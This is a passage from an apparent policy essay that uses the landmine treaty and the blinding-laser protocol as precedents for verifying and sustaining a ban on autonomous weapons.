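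Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report to each other every year and can send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of breaking it, but in the treaty's first 25 years they sent none. Campaigners and journalists did most of the checking. In 2013, after reporters and Human Rights Watch had drawn attention to mines in Yemen, the government admitted that its forces had laid them two years earlier. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Mine clearance and the end of some earlier wars also contributed to the fall.

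If premise 4 means that inspectors must be able to catch every violation, the landmine treaty doesn't meet that standard either, yet it changed what most armies own. But a buried mine stays where investigators can find it, and its victims can show them where it was. An autonomous attack may be harder to prove, because it may leave the same crater as an attack by a piloted drone.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of mining their borders against a Russian invasion. They withdrew openly instead of cheating, which suggests that they took the rule seriously. Their withdrawal also suggests that countries near a threatening neighbour may not keep a ban that weakens their defences. This is a practical reason for a treaty on autonomous weapons to exempt guns that shoot down missiles.

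The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the same convention as the current talks, prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It allows rangefinders and lasers that disable sensors, even though these can damage eyes by accident, and it provides for no inspections. It has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and nobody has confirmed that an army has used a banned laser in war since. Armies gave up little under the protocol because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Diplomats often cite it as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, but a similar promise about drones that find their own targets would be harder to keep, because such drones could reduce the need for operators and defeat jamming.

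The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Canada and its allies negotiated it outside the convention after consensus talks in 1996 produced only partial limits on mines. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate a stricter text outside the convention if the experts fail in 2028. 日本時事新聞 objects that a protocol without the major powers would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty can still influence countries outside it, though not reliably. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, but in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.
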